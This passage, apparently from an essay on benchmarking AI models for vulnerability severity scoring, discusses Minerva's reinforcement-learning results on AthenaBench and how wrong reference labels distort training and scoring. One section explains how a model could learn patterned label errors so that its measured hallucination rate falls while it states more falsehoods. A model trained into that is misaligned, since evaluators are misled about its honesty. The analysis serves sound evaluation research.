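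In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on security tasks, including severity scoring. The 32,000 training examples covered 16 tasks, with reference answers from fixed snapshots of sources such as the NVD. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt. For severity questions, the reward depended on how close the score of the model's vector was to the reference score.

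The full method adds a step for hard questions on the other tasks, such as naming a flaw's weakness type. If none of the model's eight answers earns full marks, the program shows the model the reference answer and prompts it to explain briefly why that answer is right. The program keeps the best explanations and trains the model to produce them from the original question alone.

The table shows accuracy on AthenaBench's severity test, which is based on the average gap from the reference score.

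| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.0% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 68.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.5% | 88.1% | 80.0% |

These results show that training on official labels can bring a model's scores closer to the official ones. The training records date from before 2025 and the test emphasises records from 2025, so the models were not just repeating vectors they had seen. Some of the gain probably came from learning the required format, since a model that scored 2.8% must have given many answers that the program couldn't read. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep based partly on its results on a smaller question set that overlaps with the final test.

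Some evidence supports the inference that the models learned the NVD's scoring habits. Two small models beat GPT-5's 85.4% from the original AthenaBench study, although test conditions may have differed. AthenaBench gives priority to the NVD's vectors, so a model that had learned those habits would have an advantage. But the models may also have become better at reading descriptions, and a single percentage can't separate the two effects.

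A direct experiment would use only records on which the NVD and a CNA disagree. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the NVD's scores and another on the CNA's, then test both on new disputed records. If each copy moved towards the source it was trained on, that would be strong evidence that it had learned that source's scoring habits. If both moved towards the same vectors, better judgement would be the more likely explanation.

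The reward is one reason to expect some imitation. If 60% of a group of similarly described flaws have a reference score of 9.8 and the rest have 7.5, always answering 9.8 misses by 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.92 points on average, while always answering 7.5 misses by 1.38. No score in between does better than 9.8. If the reward falls in proportion to this error, training will push the model towards the more common convention, whether or not it is correct. The model can't increase its reward by mentioning the other score, because the required output is a single vector.

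Revealing the answer carries a further risk on the other tasks. If a reference answer is wrong, good models will often fail to produce it, and the program will count the question as hard. It will then request an explanation of the wrong answer and may train the model to repeat that explanation. The filters remove poorly grounded explanations and would probably catch some of these cases, but they can't detect a wrong label directly, because an explanation passes only if its final answer matches that label. Alam and colleagues leave severity questions out of this step because the distance-based reward already gives partial credit.

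If the reference's faults are random, a model can't predict them, and a strict penalty for answers marked wrong would train it to decline more questions. If the faults follow a pattern, the model could learn to reproduce them confidently, and its measured hallucination rate would fall even as it made more false statements. MASK would not necessarily detect this, because a model that had come to treat the false answer as true would give it with or without pressure.

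### Can tolerance excuse real errors?

Any allowance for disputed references could give developers a way to explain away failures. They have much more reason to challenge the questions their model got wrong than a wrong reference that gave it credit. Past challenges support this concern. In the audit of eight cybersecurity tests, the reference answer was right in almost two-thirds of the flagged cases that the verifier checked.

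Suppose a competent source supported some of the Claude Fable 5.2 answers that were marked wrong, amounting to 2% of all the questions and about a sixth of its wrong answers. Accepting them would raise its net score from 67 to 71 but lower its hallucination rate only from 57% to about 53%, so most of the measured hallucination would remain even after correcting for the flawed reference.

These reasons justify limiting tolerance, but not ignoring disputes. An evaluator who fixes the accepted answers in advance can publish the strict and tolerant scores together to show how much of a result depends on disputed items. Invented identifiers, false attributions and wrong arithmetic would count as errors in both scores.

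Strict marking also counts some real errors as correct. A model that repeats AthenaBench's unsupported 7.8 for CVE-2025-3484 gets full marks, while one that gives the official 9.8 appears to be 2 points off.
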